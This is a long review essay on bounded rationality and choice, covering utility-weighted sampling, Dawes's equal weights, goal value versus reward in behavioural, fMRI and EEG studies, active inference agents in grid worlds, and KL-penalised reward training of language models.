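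For Russian roulette, Lieder and colleagues give the thrill of playing a utility of 1 and death a utility of minus a billion. An ordinary sampler needs 51 samples to refuse the game at least 99.99 per cent of the time, while a utility-weighted sampler needs one. Utility weighting also helps with rare opportunities. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain $1 and a ticket worth $9 on average, with a 10 per cent chance of winning $99 and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1. An agent that imagines two outcomes by utility-weighted sampling and counts votes takes the ticket 84 per cent of the time, by Lieder and colleagues' calculation. With two ordinary samples, it would take the ticket only if it imagined a win, which would happen 19 per cent of the time.

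The estimate is much less reliable than the choice based on it. If the deer draws one sample and imagines the predator, it estimates that drinking is worth −100, when the true value is −4.05. With many samples, the corrected average approaches the true value. A few samples may therefore be enough to decide whether to flee, but not how much water to give up for safety.

A more basic difficulty is that the agent seems to need the utilities before it has thought about the outcomes. Lieder and colleagues answer that if more extreme experiences leave stronger memory traces, extreme outcomes will come to mind more easily without any calculation at the time of choice. This could work for a deer that has escaped a lion, but less well for one that has never met a lion.

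As a test, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and kept the answers of the 78 who passed their attention checks. The more extreme people judged an event to be, the more they overestimated its frequency. The correlation was 0.46 for average ratings of 37 events, but only 0.14 for individual judgements. Of the five most extreme events, people overestimated murder the most, at about 160 times its true frequency. They slightly underestimated headaches.

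People may still give rare disasters too little weight when they choose. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, participants learned about gambles from experience and acted as though rare outcomes happened less often than they did. This tendency was weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme, but rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremity, so human memory may only partly correct for stakes.

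### Counting reasons and equal weights

An agent can also save effort in how it combines clues. Tallying means counting the reasons for and against something and ignoring how strong each one is. For numerical clues, the equivalent is to put them all on the same scale, make sure that each points in the right direction, and add them with equal weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared this with weights fitted by regression, the standard statistical method. The figures are correlations between predictions and outcomes, and the fitted weights had to predict cases that had not been used to fit them:

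| What was predicted | Cases per clue | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades of graduate students in Illinois | 9 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 37 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 78 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Equal weights did better in the first two tasks and clearly worse in the third, which had by far the most data. Weights fitted to a small sample pick up its chance patterns. Dawes reports that regression may need 15 or 20 cases per clue before it predicts new cases better than equal weights. The Oregon weights were based on half of the students, or about 18 cases per clue. Like shrinkage, equal weighting adds some bias but reduces noise.

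It also does little harm, because moderate changes in the weights often make little difference to the result. If two clues are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first twice has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the second twice. The two scores agree less if the clues are negatively correlated. If the clues had a correlation of −0.8, the scores would be uncorrelated, and choosing the right weights would matter a great deal.

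Equal weights don't remove the need for expertise. Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing relevant clues and knowing which way they point, but bad at combining them. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, makes a similar point about Dawes's formula for marital happiness, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. Choosing those two rates over something irrelevant, such as the rainfall in Nigeria, took some knowledge before anyone set the weights.

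A limited agent can quickly learn a clue's direction, meaning whether a higher value points to the better or the worse item. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Simsek and Buckmann (2015) studied tallying and other simple rules mathematically and on 63 data sets, and found that a few examples bring substantial progress. For example, suppose that the better of two items has the higher value on some clue 80 per cent of the time. An agent that sees one pair will learn the right direction with probability 0.80, and one that goes by the majority of five pairs will do so with probability 0.94. Estimating exactly how much the clue should count would take many more pairs.

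Tallying fails when one clue outweighs all the others together. Suppose three weak signs at the pool each favour safety by 1.2 to 1, while the rustle favours a predator by 10 to 1. The tally is three to one for safety. But if the clues are independent, the three signs together favour safety by only 1.7 to 1, so the evidence as a whole favours a predator.

Unequal stakes are a separate problem. Critics of Dawes's earlier work objected that a correlation ignores the costs of different mistakes, such as misdiagnosing a patient or rejecting a good student. Dawes replied that most such decisions involve picking the best few candidates from many, for which a good ranking is enough, and that the critics hadn't specified any costs for the diagnoses. The first reply is fair for admissions. But the deer example does specify the costs, and the deer could rank the pools well by safety without knowing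 whether the safest one is safe enough to drink from. Equal weights can give an agent an estimate of a probability or a payoff with little computation, but the agent still has to use that estimate to calculate expected value.

### Optimal for some cost

Any behaviour can look like the best use of limited resources if we decide how tight the limits were after seeing the behaviour. If the agent that chose the better action one time in ten by default now chooses it 23 per cent of the time, we can say that its β is 1, and if it does so 86 per cent of the time, that its β is 4. Some β makes any figure between 0 and 100 per cent optimal, although β must be negative if the figure is below 10.

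*The Bayesian boom* summarises a broader version of this criticism by Bowers and Davis. They argue that researchers can choose prior beliefs, likelihoods and utilities so freely that their models often can't be proved wrong, and can explain almost any behaviour as optimal. Researchers can also choose the costs. *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory*, for example, explains how precisely people remember several items by balancing errors against the cost of the memory resource, but the weight on that cost is a free parameter. In the simulations in *Pause before action*, the benefit of thinking levels off but never falls, so there is a best time to stop only once the researchers add a cost that grows with time.

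Researchers can't assume that a mind makes the best use of its resources just because it evolved, and that they only have to discover how it does so. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* offers a proof that finding such a mind is an intractable problem, meaning roughly that the work grows too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic process, including evolution, to solve every case. Evolution could still find good solutions to many cases.

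The theory makes predictions if we hold the agent's default and its β fixed. For example, an agent that chooses the better action 23 per cent of the time when the advantage is 1 should choose it 45 per cent of the time when the advantage is 2. A strict test would be to estimate β in one task and use it unchanged in another.

*Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) is about why people seem to discard information when they judge which of several colours is the most common in a display. In the original task, whenever people chose between two colours, one of them was the most common colour overall, so they could do well without keeping track of the rest. The researchers replaced half of these trials with choices between two less common colours. They predicted beforehand that behaviour would shift towards the model they expected to fit when people need to represent all the colours. This tests whether people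 adapt to what a task demands, and it doesn't depend on a penalty for computation chosen to fit the results. But the prediction covers only the direction of the change, so it would be compatible with many different penalties.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares people with AI models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. People sometimes give up early on a problem where a model continues. Either choice could be sensible, because continuing is worthwhile only while the expected improvement exceeds the cost of more computation, and that improvement can't be inferred from how long each one works. The paper therefore proposes an experiment that would randomly assign the same model different reasoning budgets on the same problem. The change in its success rate would measure the benefit of the extra computation. Researchers could then compare this benefit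 with a price for computation set before seeing any answers.

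## What human choices and brains track

Experimenters who study choice usually ask people to pick the item they like best. The most valuable item is then also the one that best fits the task, so experimenters can't tell which property the brain tracks. They can separate the two by asking people to pick the worst item, which has low reward but high goal value, meaning that it serves the current task well.

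### Picking the worst of four

*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) reports two main studies with 30 people each. Participants first rated products from 0 to 10 by how much they would like to have them. The researchers used the ratings to build sets of four products, with some sets rated much higher overall than others. In one block of trials people picked the product they most preferred, and in another the one they least preferred. Each person made 120 choices in the first study and 144 in the second, which took place in a brain scanner.

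Earlier experiments had found that people choose faster when all their options are good. If the prospect of reward makes people quicker, a better set should speed up both tasks. If goal value matters instead, a better set should speed up choices of the best product and slow down choices of the worst. The numbers below are slopes for the logarithm of response time, so a negative number means faster choices:

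| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reward, when choosing the best | −0.33 | −0.39 |
| Overall reward, when choosing the worst | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Overall goal value, both tasks | −0.37 | −0.38 |
| Overall reward, both tasks, allowing for goal value | 0.05 | −0.01 |

The values in the last row are too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of reward reversed when the instruction changed, and an earlier memory experiment had found a similar reversal. People asked which of two items they had seen more often answered faster when both were frequent, but people asked which they had seen less often answered faster when both were rare.

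In a follow-up study, people who only ever chose the worst product showed the same slowing, so it didn't depend on having the usual task for comparison. In another, people received one of the products based on which ones they had marked as best or worst, and overall reward still had no effect on speed.

Frömer and colleagues used an accumulator model in which the options compete. The model reproduced behavior in both tasks when its inputs were goal values, but only in the ordinary task when they were reward values.

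### Looking at the item that fits the task

People tend to choose the item they look at longer, and a popular explanation is that looking at an item increases its value. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, tested this with 31 hungry people, who first bid on various snacks. They then saw the snacks in pairs and picked the one they wanted to eat in the "like" version, or the one they wanted to avoid in the "dislike" version.

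People looked longer at the more valuable snack in the "like" version and at the less valuable one in the "dislike" version. In both, they were more likely to select the snack they had looked at longer. People often look last at whatever they are about to select, which could produce this pattern by itself, but the pattern remained when the researchers removed the last two looks from every trial. Another 32 people chose between two circles of dots. They looked longer at the circle with more dots when they had to find that one, and at the circle with fewer dots when they had to find that one instead.

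With only two options, looking at the worse snack helps the comparison as much as looking at the better one, so there is no obvious reason to look at either one more. Sepulveda and colleagues suggest that people use a strategy that works well with larger sets.

### The task changes the payoffs

It is tempting to conclude from these experiments that people rank options by evidence that each is the right answer, and not by value. But the instruction also changes what each response is worth. Suppose someone values crisps at 6 and a biscuit at 2, and that rejecting one snack means eating the other:

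| Snack | Payoff for selecting it under "like" | Payoff for selecting it under "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
| Crisps | 6 | 2 |
| Biscuit | 2 | 6 |

An agent that maximises expected value selects the biscuit under "dislike", exactly as people did.

The response times are harder to explain this way. If both snacks are good, both responses lead to a good snack, whatever the instruction. An accumulator that took in the payoffs of responses should therefore be fast for good options in both tasks, but Frömer and colleagues found that people were slow to pick the worst of a good set. The accumulator seems to take in how well each item fits the instruction, which resembles evidence for the claim "this is the one to pick". But people still have to value the products to work out that fit. In these tasks, one kind of error is also about as bad as another, so ranking by expected value and ranking by evidence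 agree anyway. The experiments show that accumulators take in goal value, but they don't show that evidence replaces utility.

A task with unequal stakes is more informative. *Dissociable neural mechanisms track evidence accumulation for selection of attention versus action* (Shenhav, Straccia and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people judged whether most dots were moving up or down and whether most were red or blue. They answered both questions with a single left or right press and earned money for each correct answer. In the later part of the experiment, a correct answer about one feature paid twice as much as a correct answer about the other.

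Suppose a correct answer pays 2 for one feature and 1 for the other. The left button is correct for the better-paid feature with probability 0.6, and the right button is correct for the other feature with probability 0.9. Pressing left is then worth 2 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.3 on average, and pressing right is worth 2 × 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.7, so the right button has the higher expected value. But the left button has a 0.6 chance of being the better one, because whichever press gets the better-paid answer right always earns more. An agent that ranked actions by that chance would ignore the lower-paid feature completely. An agent that added up evidence without regard to pay would weight both features equally, while expected value weights them roughly 2 to 1.

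People gave the feature with the larger payoff about 4.2 times the weight of the other, though the other still clearly influenced their choices. They came closer to expected value than to either alternative, but they overweighted the larger payoff. Simulations by Shenhav and colleagues suggest that this overweighting can be the best strategy if attending to both features takes effort. The amount of effort is an assumption, so the result doesn't show that people maximised expected value exactly.

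### Better options, faster choices

People choose faster between two equally good options when both are better, an effect called magnitude sensitivity. A process that tracks only the difference between the options doesn't account for this, because the difference is zero however good they are. A race between separate accumulators, one for each option, can explain it. If each option needs 12 units of support to win, then without noise the race takes 6 seconds when both gain 2 units a second and 3 seconds when both gain 4.

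Pirrone and colleagues (2018), in *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making*, compared two explanations of why the quality of two equal options affects how fast people choose between them. In Tajima and colleagues' theory of optimal deliberation, people should choose faster when the environment as a whole is rich, but the quality of one equal pair should make no difference. Pirrone and colleagues instead attribute the effect to what happens within each choice. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* found the effect again when people had to pick the brightest of three equally bright grey patches. Its experiments also included slime moulds, which are single-celled organisms without neurons.

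People might also choose more accurately when their options are better. In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos*, Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022) defend their finding that people are better at telling high-value options apart, while their critics think people may just be more motivated when the options are good. *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy* (2025) reports faster choices across various tasks and species but no consistent gain in accuracy, so better discrimination is unlikely to be the general explanation for the speed.

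Expected value can also explain magnitude sensitivity if delay reduces rewards proportionally. If each second of thought reduces the value of a lunch by 5 per cent, waiting a second reduces the value by about 0.1 when both lunches are worth about 2, and by about 0.5 when both are worth about 10. If another second of thought is equally useful in both cases, a person should decide sooner between the better lunches.

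This explanation doesn't fit the choose-worst results well, because people chose more slowly when the options were good. But the main choices in Frömer and colleagues' study were hypothetical, and choosing slowly didn't make the product worse. A simple test would be to show people equally bright grey patches and ask for the darkest. If goal value determines how fast people choose, they should be slower when the patches are brighter.

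### Surprise against value

Active inference predicts instead that an agent choosing between two options with the same expected utility should prefer the one with the less predictable outcome, because its score for a plan rewards entropy. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, using 20 students who had not eaten for at least three and a half hours. In each of 300 trials, a student chose between two lotteries, each containing one to four different snacks from the middle six of that student's ranking. Every snack in a lottery had the same chance of being the prize, and at the end the student received the prize from one of the chosen lotteries. In half of the trials, the lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks.

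If one lottery contains four equally good snacks and another contains only one of them, an agent that ranks by expected utility is indifferent between the two. An agent that minimises surprise adds the entropy, ln 4 (about 1.39), to the larger lottery's score. If it chooses in proportion to the exponential of the score, it takes the larger lottery four times out of five.

The students favoured lotteries with higher expected utility, and most also favoured more snacks. Fourteen students clearly preferred entropy, three clearly disliked it, and the other three showed no clear preference either way. In trials where the surprise model strongly predicted one choice and the utility model did not, 75 per cent of choices matched the surprise model's prediction.

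The surprise model also fitted better overall, but the advantage was uneven. By the researchers' scores, it did better for 15 students and expected utility for five, and a single student accounts for about two thirds of the difference in total score. The researchers also used a comparison that is less sensitive to outliers, and it favoured the surprise model too. The original scores allowed each student a different level of consistency. When the researchers fixed that level for everyone, the two totals were almost equal, with expected utility slightly ahead.

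A more serious problem is that entropy in this experiment is just the number of different snacks. The students may have liked variety, or pictures with more in them. Chance picked the snack, so a larger lottery gave the student no further choice, although Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the behaviour as keeping one's options open. They also ran a version with colours instead of snacks, and the 19 students in it also preferred more possibilities. But in 180 nearly identical trials, an unpredictable colour may have been a small reward in itself.

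The winning model adds entropy to expected utility, although the paper's title opposes surprise to value. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (2021), which cites the experiment as support, accordingly calls surprise minimisation an extension of utility maximisation. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include an entropy bonus, but argue that their theory requires a preference for entropy, whereas a utility theorist has to add one.

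Later work has mostly tested other parts of the theory. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* (2024) examines how people work out which of several decisions produced which outcome. It compares a surprise model with four models that lack this inference, so a better fit for the surprise model would show that people infer causes, but not that they prefer entropy to value.

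*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) uses simulations to predict that, other things being equal, a curious agent should prefer a gamble whose odds it can still learn. Suppose people may draw one ball, once, from either of Keynes's two urns, one with a known mixture and one with an unknown mixture, and win if the ball is white. The expected utility is the same for both urns. Active inference with this kind of curiosity favours the unknown urn, while aversion to ambiguity favours the known one. Most of Ellsberg's respondents avoided bets on unknown proportions, which suggests that aversion to ambiguity would outweigh curiosity.

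### Goal value in the brain

Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav scanned the people in their second study with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to neural activity. They looked at two regions that earlier studies had linked to value, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the front of the brain near the midline. "Overall" in the next table means the average of the four products, and "relative" means the chosen product compared with the rest:

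| | Slope for brain activity | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal value | 0.16 | Yes |
| Relative goal value | 0.22 | Yes |
| Overall reward | 0.21 | Yes |
| Relative reward | −0.03 | No |

If these regions compared the products by reward, relative reward should have had an effect. Overall reward had an effect whichever product people were looking for, but Frömer and colleagues doubt that this effect is part of making the choice. People's ratings of how much they liked a set also followed its overall reward and not its goal value, so the signal may reflect an automatic reaction to seeing attractive things. The researchers add that single neurons might show a different pattern.

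Other studies partly agree. In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (2021), people chose items by how useful they were for a given goal. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the difference in usefulness for that goal, with no sign of the items' monetary value or their usefulness for a different goal. *Can we have a second helping?* (2022), a preregistered replication, found that activity in this region followed how much people wanted to eat a food more closely when they were deciding than when they were rating its taste. But in *Decomposition of Reinforcement Learning Deficits in Disordered Gambling* (2024), activity there followed the average value of the options, with no significant effect of chosen minus unchosen value. The relative signal is therefore easier to find in some tasks than in others.

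Shenhav and colleagues' experiment with dots gives the clearest sign of a brain signal that combines evidence with payoffs. When one feature of the dots paid twice as much as the other, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded 1.99 times as strongly to evidence about it. The estimate for each feature has a large margin of error, so the match with the payoffs is less exact than it looks. Activity in another region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, predicted how strongly each person favoured the better-paid feature, but the ventromedial signal did not. A signal can therefore weight evidence by payoffs, as expected value requires, without controlling the choice.

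### Does the brain need values?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may usually choose without computing values. Such a value would be a number that measures any item's worth on a single scale, regardless of what else is on offer. Many researchers have reported such values in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Hayden and Niv point out that attention, planned movements and the identity of an item all vary with its value, so a neuron that responds to any of these can appear to encode value. In one early study, neurons responded weakly to an option beside a better one and strongly to the same option beside a worse one, which looks more like a preference between the available options than a value on a fixed scale.

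They propose instead that the brain learns directly what to do. In an actor-critic model, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation. The actor makes an action more likely when the result is better than expected and less likely when it is worse. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough learning, the actor's weights may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves perfectly, but its weights no longer show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

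They also cite a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues. Participants learned which of two options gave rewards more often, and which of two other options gave punishments less often. Later, participants had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to take the punishing option, though it was worth less. This makes sense if they had learned "choose this one" and "avoid that one" instead of a value for each option.

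*Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, a 2015 commentary on an earlier paper by Piantadosi and Hayden, had already disputed part of this argument. It argues that animals and people constantly trade different kinds of goods, such as work for food. The rule that Piantadosi and Hayden proposed can't explain those choices, and much of the evidence for value signals comes from them. For example, a study described in the 2024 review *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* found one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex whose activity tracked people's willingness to pay for money, trinkets and snacks.

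Researchers also dispute whether some apparent value signals are statistical accidents, since neural activity and learned values both drift slowly over an experiment and can correlate by chance. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) applied stricter tests to recordings from the striatum, the frontal cortex and the hippocampus, and concluded that such drift can't fully explain the value signals there. But these signals were mixed with signals about other parts of the decision. According to *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015), researchers have found value-related activity even in the visual cortex, where it may adjust how the brain processes an image without helping to compare options.

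The critics are probably right that a correlation with value does not establish a common currency, but expected value can still be part of the explanation. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that reinforcement learning has to add up different rewards, and in that sense requires a common scale for them. In their actor-critic example, the critic learns an expected sum of rewards and the actor learns to maximise it. If Hayden and Niv are right, people may follow expected value, at least roughly, without consulting a value for each option when they choose.

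### Accumulation or overlapping signals?

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, seemed to let researchers watch evidence build up in the brain and check directly what goes into the total. A signal near the top and back of the head, the centroparietal positivity, rises before people respond. It rises faster when the evidence is stronger and peaks at about the moment of response, as an accumulator should.

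Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, argue that averaging can create this pattern. Suppose every trial contains only one brief wave, 350 milliseconds after a picture appears. In fast trials, with responses after 500 to 600 milliseconds, the wave comes 150 to 250 milliseconds before the response. In slow trials, with responses after 700 to 1,100 milliseconds, it comes 350 to 750 milliseconds before. Averaging the trials aligned to the response then produces a steep rise for fast trials and a low, gradual one for slow trials, although nothing accumulated.

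In their own experiment, people typically took about 1.7 seconds to choose between two products, long enough to separate brain activity that follows the picture from activity that precedes the response. The activity after the picture reflected how much people liked the pair, and the activity before the response reflected how difficult the choice was. Neither behaved like an accumulator. The activity before the response, for instance, peaked more than half a second too early and was stronger when the choice was easy. The researchers then re-analysed four earlier data sets, one on snack choices and three on perception. A standard analysis found the rising signal before the response in all four, but it disappeared when they used deconvolution, which models the two kinds of activity together.

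O’Connell, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing away common neural choice signals does not make them artifacts*, reply that the analysis of the perceptual data is critically flawed. Their simulations indicate that deconvolution can't reliably show whether an accumulation signal is present. The difficulty is that accumulation starts after the picture appears and ends near the response, so it doesn't belong wholly to either event. In the 2024 paper's simulations, however, signs of accumulation survived deconvolution at one event or the other. The two groups therefore disagree about what a real accumulator would look like after deconvolution, and re-analysing the same data won't settle that.

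Newer experiments support different conclusions. *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* (2025) presented evidence in separate samples and found that the centroparietal signal mostly jumped briefly after each sample instead of building up over the trial, which suggests that it reflects changes in belief more than the running total. *Song Familiarity Relies on Evidence Accumulation* (2026) used deconvolution to separate the overlapping signals and still concluded that people accumulate evidence as they recognise a song. Grogan, Vermeylen and colleagues (2026), in *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports*, argue that accumulation also produces people's later judgements of confidence. Weindel, Borst and van Maanen, in *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram*,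 try to avoid the averaging problem by locating the neural events between picture and response in individual trials.

If the EEG signal turns out to be an artefact, accumulator models can still be right about choices and response times, since they fit behaviour without it. But researchers could no longer use the signal to find out whether people accumulate reward, goal value or evidence.

### An experiment that would decide

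None of these experiments included an option like the deer's watching, which can have the highest expected value but is never the best action in any state. Suppose people hear the rat's high and low tones and have three buttons, with these payoffs:

| | Left is correct | Right is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Press left | 10 | 0 |
| Press right | 0 | 10 |
| Press middle | 6 | 6 |

Someone who ranks the buttons by their chance of being best never presses the middle one, while someone who maximises expected value presses it whenever the probability that left is correct is between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who minimises surprise may also press it, but adds an entropy bonus to the two risky buttons. With an inverse temperature of 1 per point, the middle button therefore scores highest only when the probability is between about 0.47 and 0.53. If the experimenter multiplied every payoff by ten, that range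 would widen to between 0.41 and 0.59, while the range for expected value would stay the same.

The experimenter would also have to measure each person's attitude to risk in choices without tones, because a cautious person presses the middle button more often. The choices with tones would then test all three rankings, and changing the size of the payoffs would show whether a person prefers entropy or is just inconsistent.

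To test the disputed claim that the brain represents values, Hayden and Niv propose checking whether neurons respond to a new combination of two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice as they do to a single offer of 0.2. The responses should match if the neurons encode value on a common scale, but need not match if they encode the identity of the offer. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025) takes a related approach with people, who bid for single items and for bundles, then chose in a scanner between each of these and a sum of money. The sum was the person's median bid for single items or for bundles, depending on which was offered, so people accepted both about equally often. A signal that only compares an offer with the money should therefore be similar for both, whereas a signal of absolute value should be higher for bundles, which were worth more.

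Neither design reverses the goal. If an experimenter repeated the juice test and asked for the smaller offer, a neuron that encodes reward should respond to the pair as it does to 0.2 millilitres, in the same direction as before, while a neuron that encodes goal value should reverse its response.

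## What artificial agents gain and lose

Programmers decide what most artificial agents rank their actions by, so researchers don't have to infer it from behaviour. They can change the objective, keep the rest of the agent the same and measure the difference in its score.

### Reward learners and information seekers

Early comparisons between active inference agents and reinforcement learners rarely isolated the effect of the objective. If an active inference agent's model lists the two places where a goal might be, it can find the goal with one look, while a learner without such a model needs many attempts. The difference in their scores then mainly reflects what each agent knew at the start.

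*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) used a better control. Its agent learned its own model of each task and ranked plans by the free energy of the expected future, which credits information as well as preferred outcomes. This agent was compared with a copy that ignored the information term, on two tasks that rewarded only success. In the mountain car problem, where the car now had to learn how its world worked, the full agent performed optimally after a single trial, while the reward-only copy on average failed to explore well enough. In the other task, Cup Catch, the two agents did about equally well and reached their best performance after about 20 episodes. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that random movements are enough to find the reward there, so deliberate exploration adds little.

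Their agent also made a simulated cheetah run and flip better than a standard reinforcement learner did after 100 episodes. But that learner had no model of its environment, so the advantage may be due more to having a model than to the agent's objective.

*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference agents often match classical reinforcement learners on standard benchmarks, though most of these agents still depend on a learned model of the world. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) warns against separating the two approaches sharply, because a reinforcement learner can receive a bonus for gaining information and an active inference agent can plan with a reinforcement learning algorithm. It is therefore more useful to compare agents that have a particular term in their objective with agents that lack it.

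### Changing only the objective

The grid-world experiments of Nuijten and colleagues also show that an agent's performance depends on which kind of information it values. The scanner in Frozen Lake makes every later reading precise, whereas checking a rock in RockSample gives a single reading. In Frozen Lake, an older method that penalises ambiguous readings but does not reward learning about the layout did as well as the agent with both corrections. But it never checked a rock in RockSample, and in Wumpus World it did no better than the agent with only the planning correction.

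Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, designed a maze to find out when information is useful. One of two places is the goal, and a cue reveals which. Visiting the cue takes a step and then drops the agent at a random place. Reaching the goal pays 1 and ending at a wrong place pays −1, provided the agent has kept a control knob at its highest setting. At lower settings the agent tends to slide into a safe place that pays 0.33. Each method played 100 episodes:

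| Method | Average reward | Reached the goal | Visited the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 0.33 | 0% | 0% |
| Planning correction only | −0.12 | 44% | 0% |
| Information terms | 0.97 | 98% | 100% |
| Information terms, but later actions can't depend on later states | −0.06 | 1% | 100% |
| Standard expected free energy, with fixed sequences of actions | 0.07 | 12% | 55% |
| Sophisticated inference | 0.93 | 95% | 100% |

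The first three methods used the same inference procedure and differed only in their objective. The fourth kept the information terms but had to plan its actions without regard to where it would end up or what the cue would reveal. It visited the cue every time but almost never reached the goal, because valuing information is of little use to an agent that can't plan to act on it.

An agent that calculated expected reward correctly would also visit the cue, because a guess between the two places is worth 0 on average, the safe place 0.33 and an informed choice 1. The agent with only the planning correction guessed, so it can't have been maximising expected reward. One likely reason is that its plans allowed later actions to depend on which place was the goal even if it hadn't visited the cue, so it could plan as if it would know the goal anyway.

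### Agents that learn their own model

*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) tested agents that have to learn either what their observations mean or what their actions do. All the agents used the same method for learning and inference.

In the first task, the short route to the goal passes through fog, where the agent can't tell its location, and a longer route avoids it. In the second, the short route succeeds half the time, while a detour through doors is safe. At first the agent doesn't know where the doors lead. The figures for the fog task are averages over five runs, and the other two columns come from three runs:

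| Objective | Fog: goals in 100 episodes | Doors: goals in 300 episodes | Doors, if the agent knows where they lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, planning correction and information terms | 95.8 | 300 | 300 |
| Preferences and planning correction | 81.4 | 146 | 300 |
| Preferences only | 47.4 | 158 | 146 |

The second agent took the detour when it knew where the doors led, but it never opened one to find out. Its initial model assigned equal probability to all 20 places a door might lead, which gave the detour a 0.265 chance of reaching the goal in time. The short route's chance was 0.5, so with that model the agent took the short route in every episode.

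That is the right choice for a single episode, but not for 300. A failed attempt at the detour loses half a goal on average, whereas finding a safe route gains half a goal in every later episode. An agent that maximised expected reward over the whole experiment would therefore try the doors early. As in RockSample, the information terms substitute for that longer calculation.

This task favours an agent that prefers uncertainty, because the unknown route is also the safe one. When Waldeck prevented the full agent from learning about the doors, it still took the detour in all 300 episodes, apparently because that route was the most unpredictable. A version without the general preference for unpredictable outcomes reached the goal 298 times when it could learn and never when it couldn't, so its success did depend on learning.

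In the fog task, an agent that lost the credit for learning but kept the penalty for ambiguous observations bumped into the wall beside its starting point in all 500 episodes. Every place it had not visited seemed as ambiguous as possible, so it behaved much like an agent that stays in the dark room. Waldeck also lists conditions for the advantage: the agent must be able to survive exploring, the unknown area must be small enough for curiosity to run out, and learning must change which route is best. A deer that explored every pool to learn which ones attract lions would fail the first condition.

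### When curiosity costs reward

An agent that values information for its own sake may keep giving up reward to get it after it stops being useful, or may stop exploring too early. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* proves results about both problems for agents whose reward function stays the same. It measures both problems by regret, as Piray did.

An active inference agent with a fixed inverse temperature always has some chance of taking a worse action, so its regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, however much it learns. If the agent instead always takes the plan with the best score, it may abandon the best action for good, because the bonus for exploring can become too small to correct an unlucky underestimate. The bonus depends on the information gained from another visit, which shrinks in proportion to the number of visits, while the typical error in an estimated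 value shrinks only with the square root of that number. Between the 100th and the 10,000th visit, the information gain falls to about a hundredth and the error to about a tenth.

An agent can solve this problem by taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor. But the resulting guarantee is no better than one it can get by counting its visits.

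Information gain has an advantage when an opponent sees the agent's data and then chooses a new goal for each episode. A bonus based on the value of one goal can fail badly for the next, while information about how the world works remains useful for any goal. These worst-case mathematical results don't show how large the effects are in ordinary tasks. According to the paper, AI systems supplied the counterexamples behind the lower bounds on regret, and the two researchers checked the work repeatedly.

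### Training a language model with reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. Developers often train it further with a reward, such as a score from a second model that has learned which replies people prefer. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The combined objective is the same as Ortega and Braun's, with the original model as the default behaviour, and its optimum is

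new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(β × reward)

where 1 ÷ β is again the price of moving away. Suppose there are three possible replies:

| Reply | Reward | Original probability | Optimum when β is 1 | Optimum when β is 5 | Optimum without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 1 |

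*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the original model as a prior and the exponential of the scaled reward as a likelihood. On this reading, training approximates the posterior, and reward is evidence about which replies the model should give.

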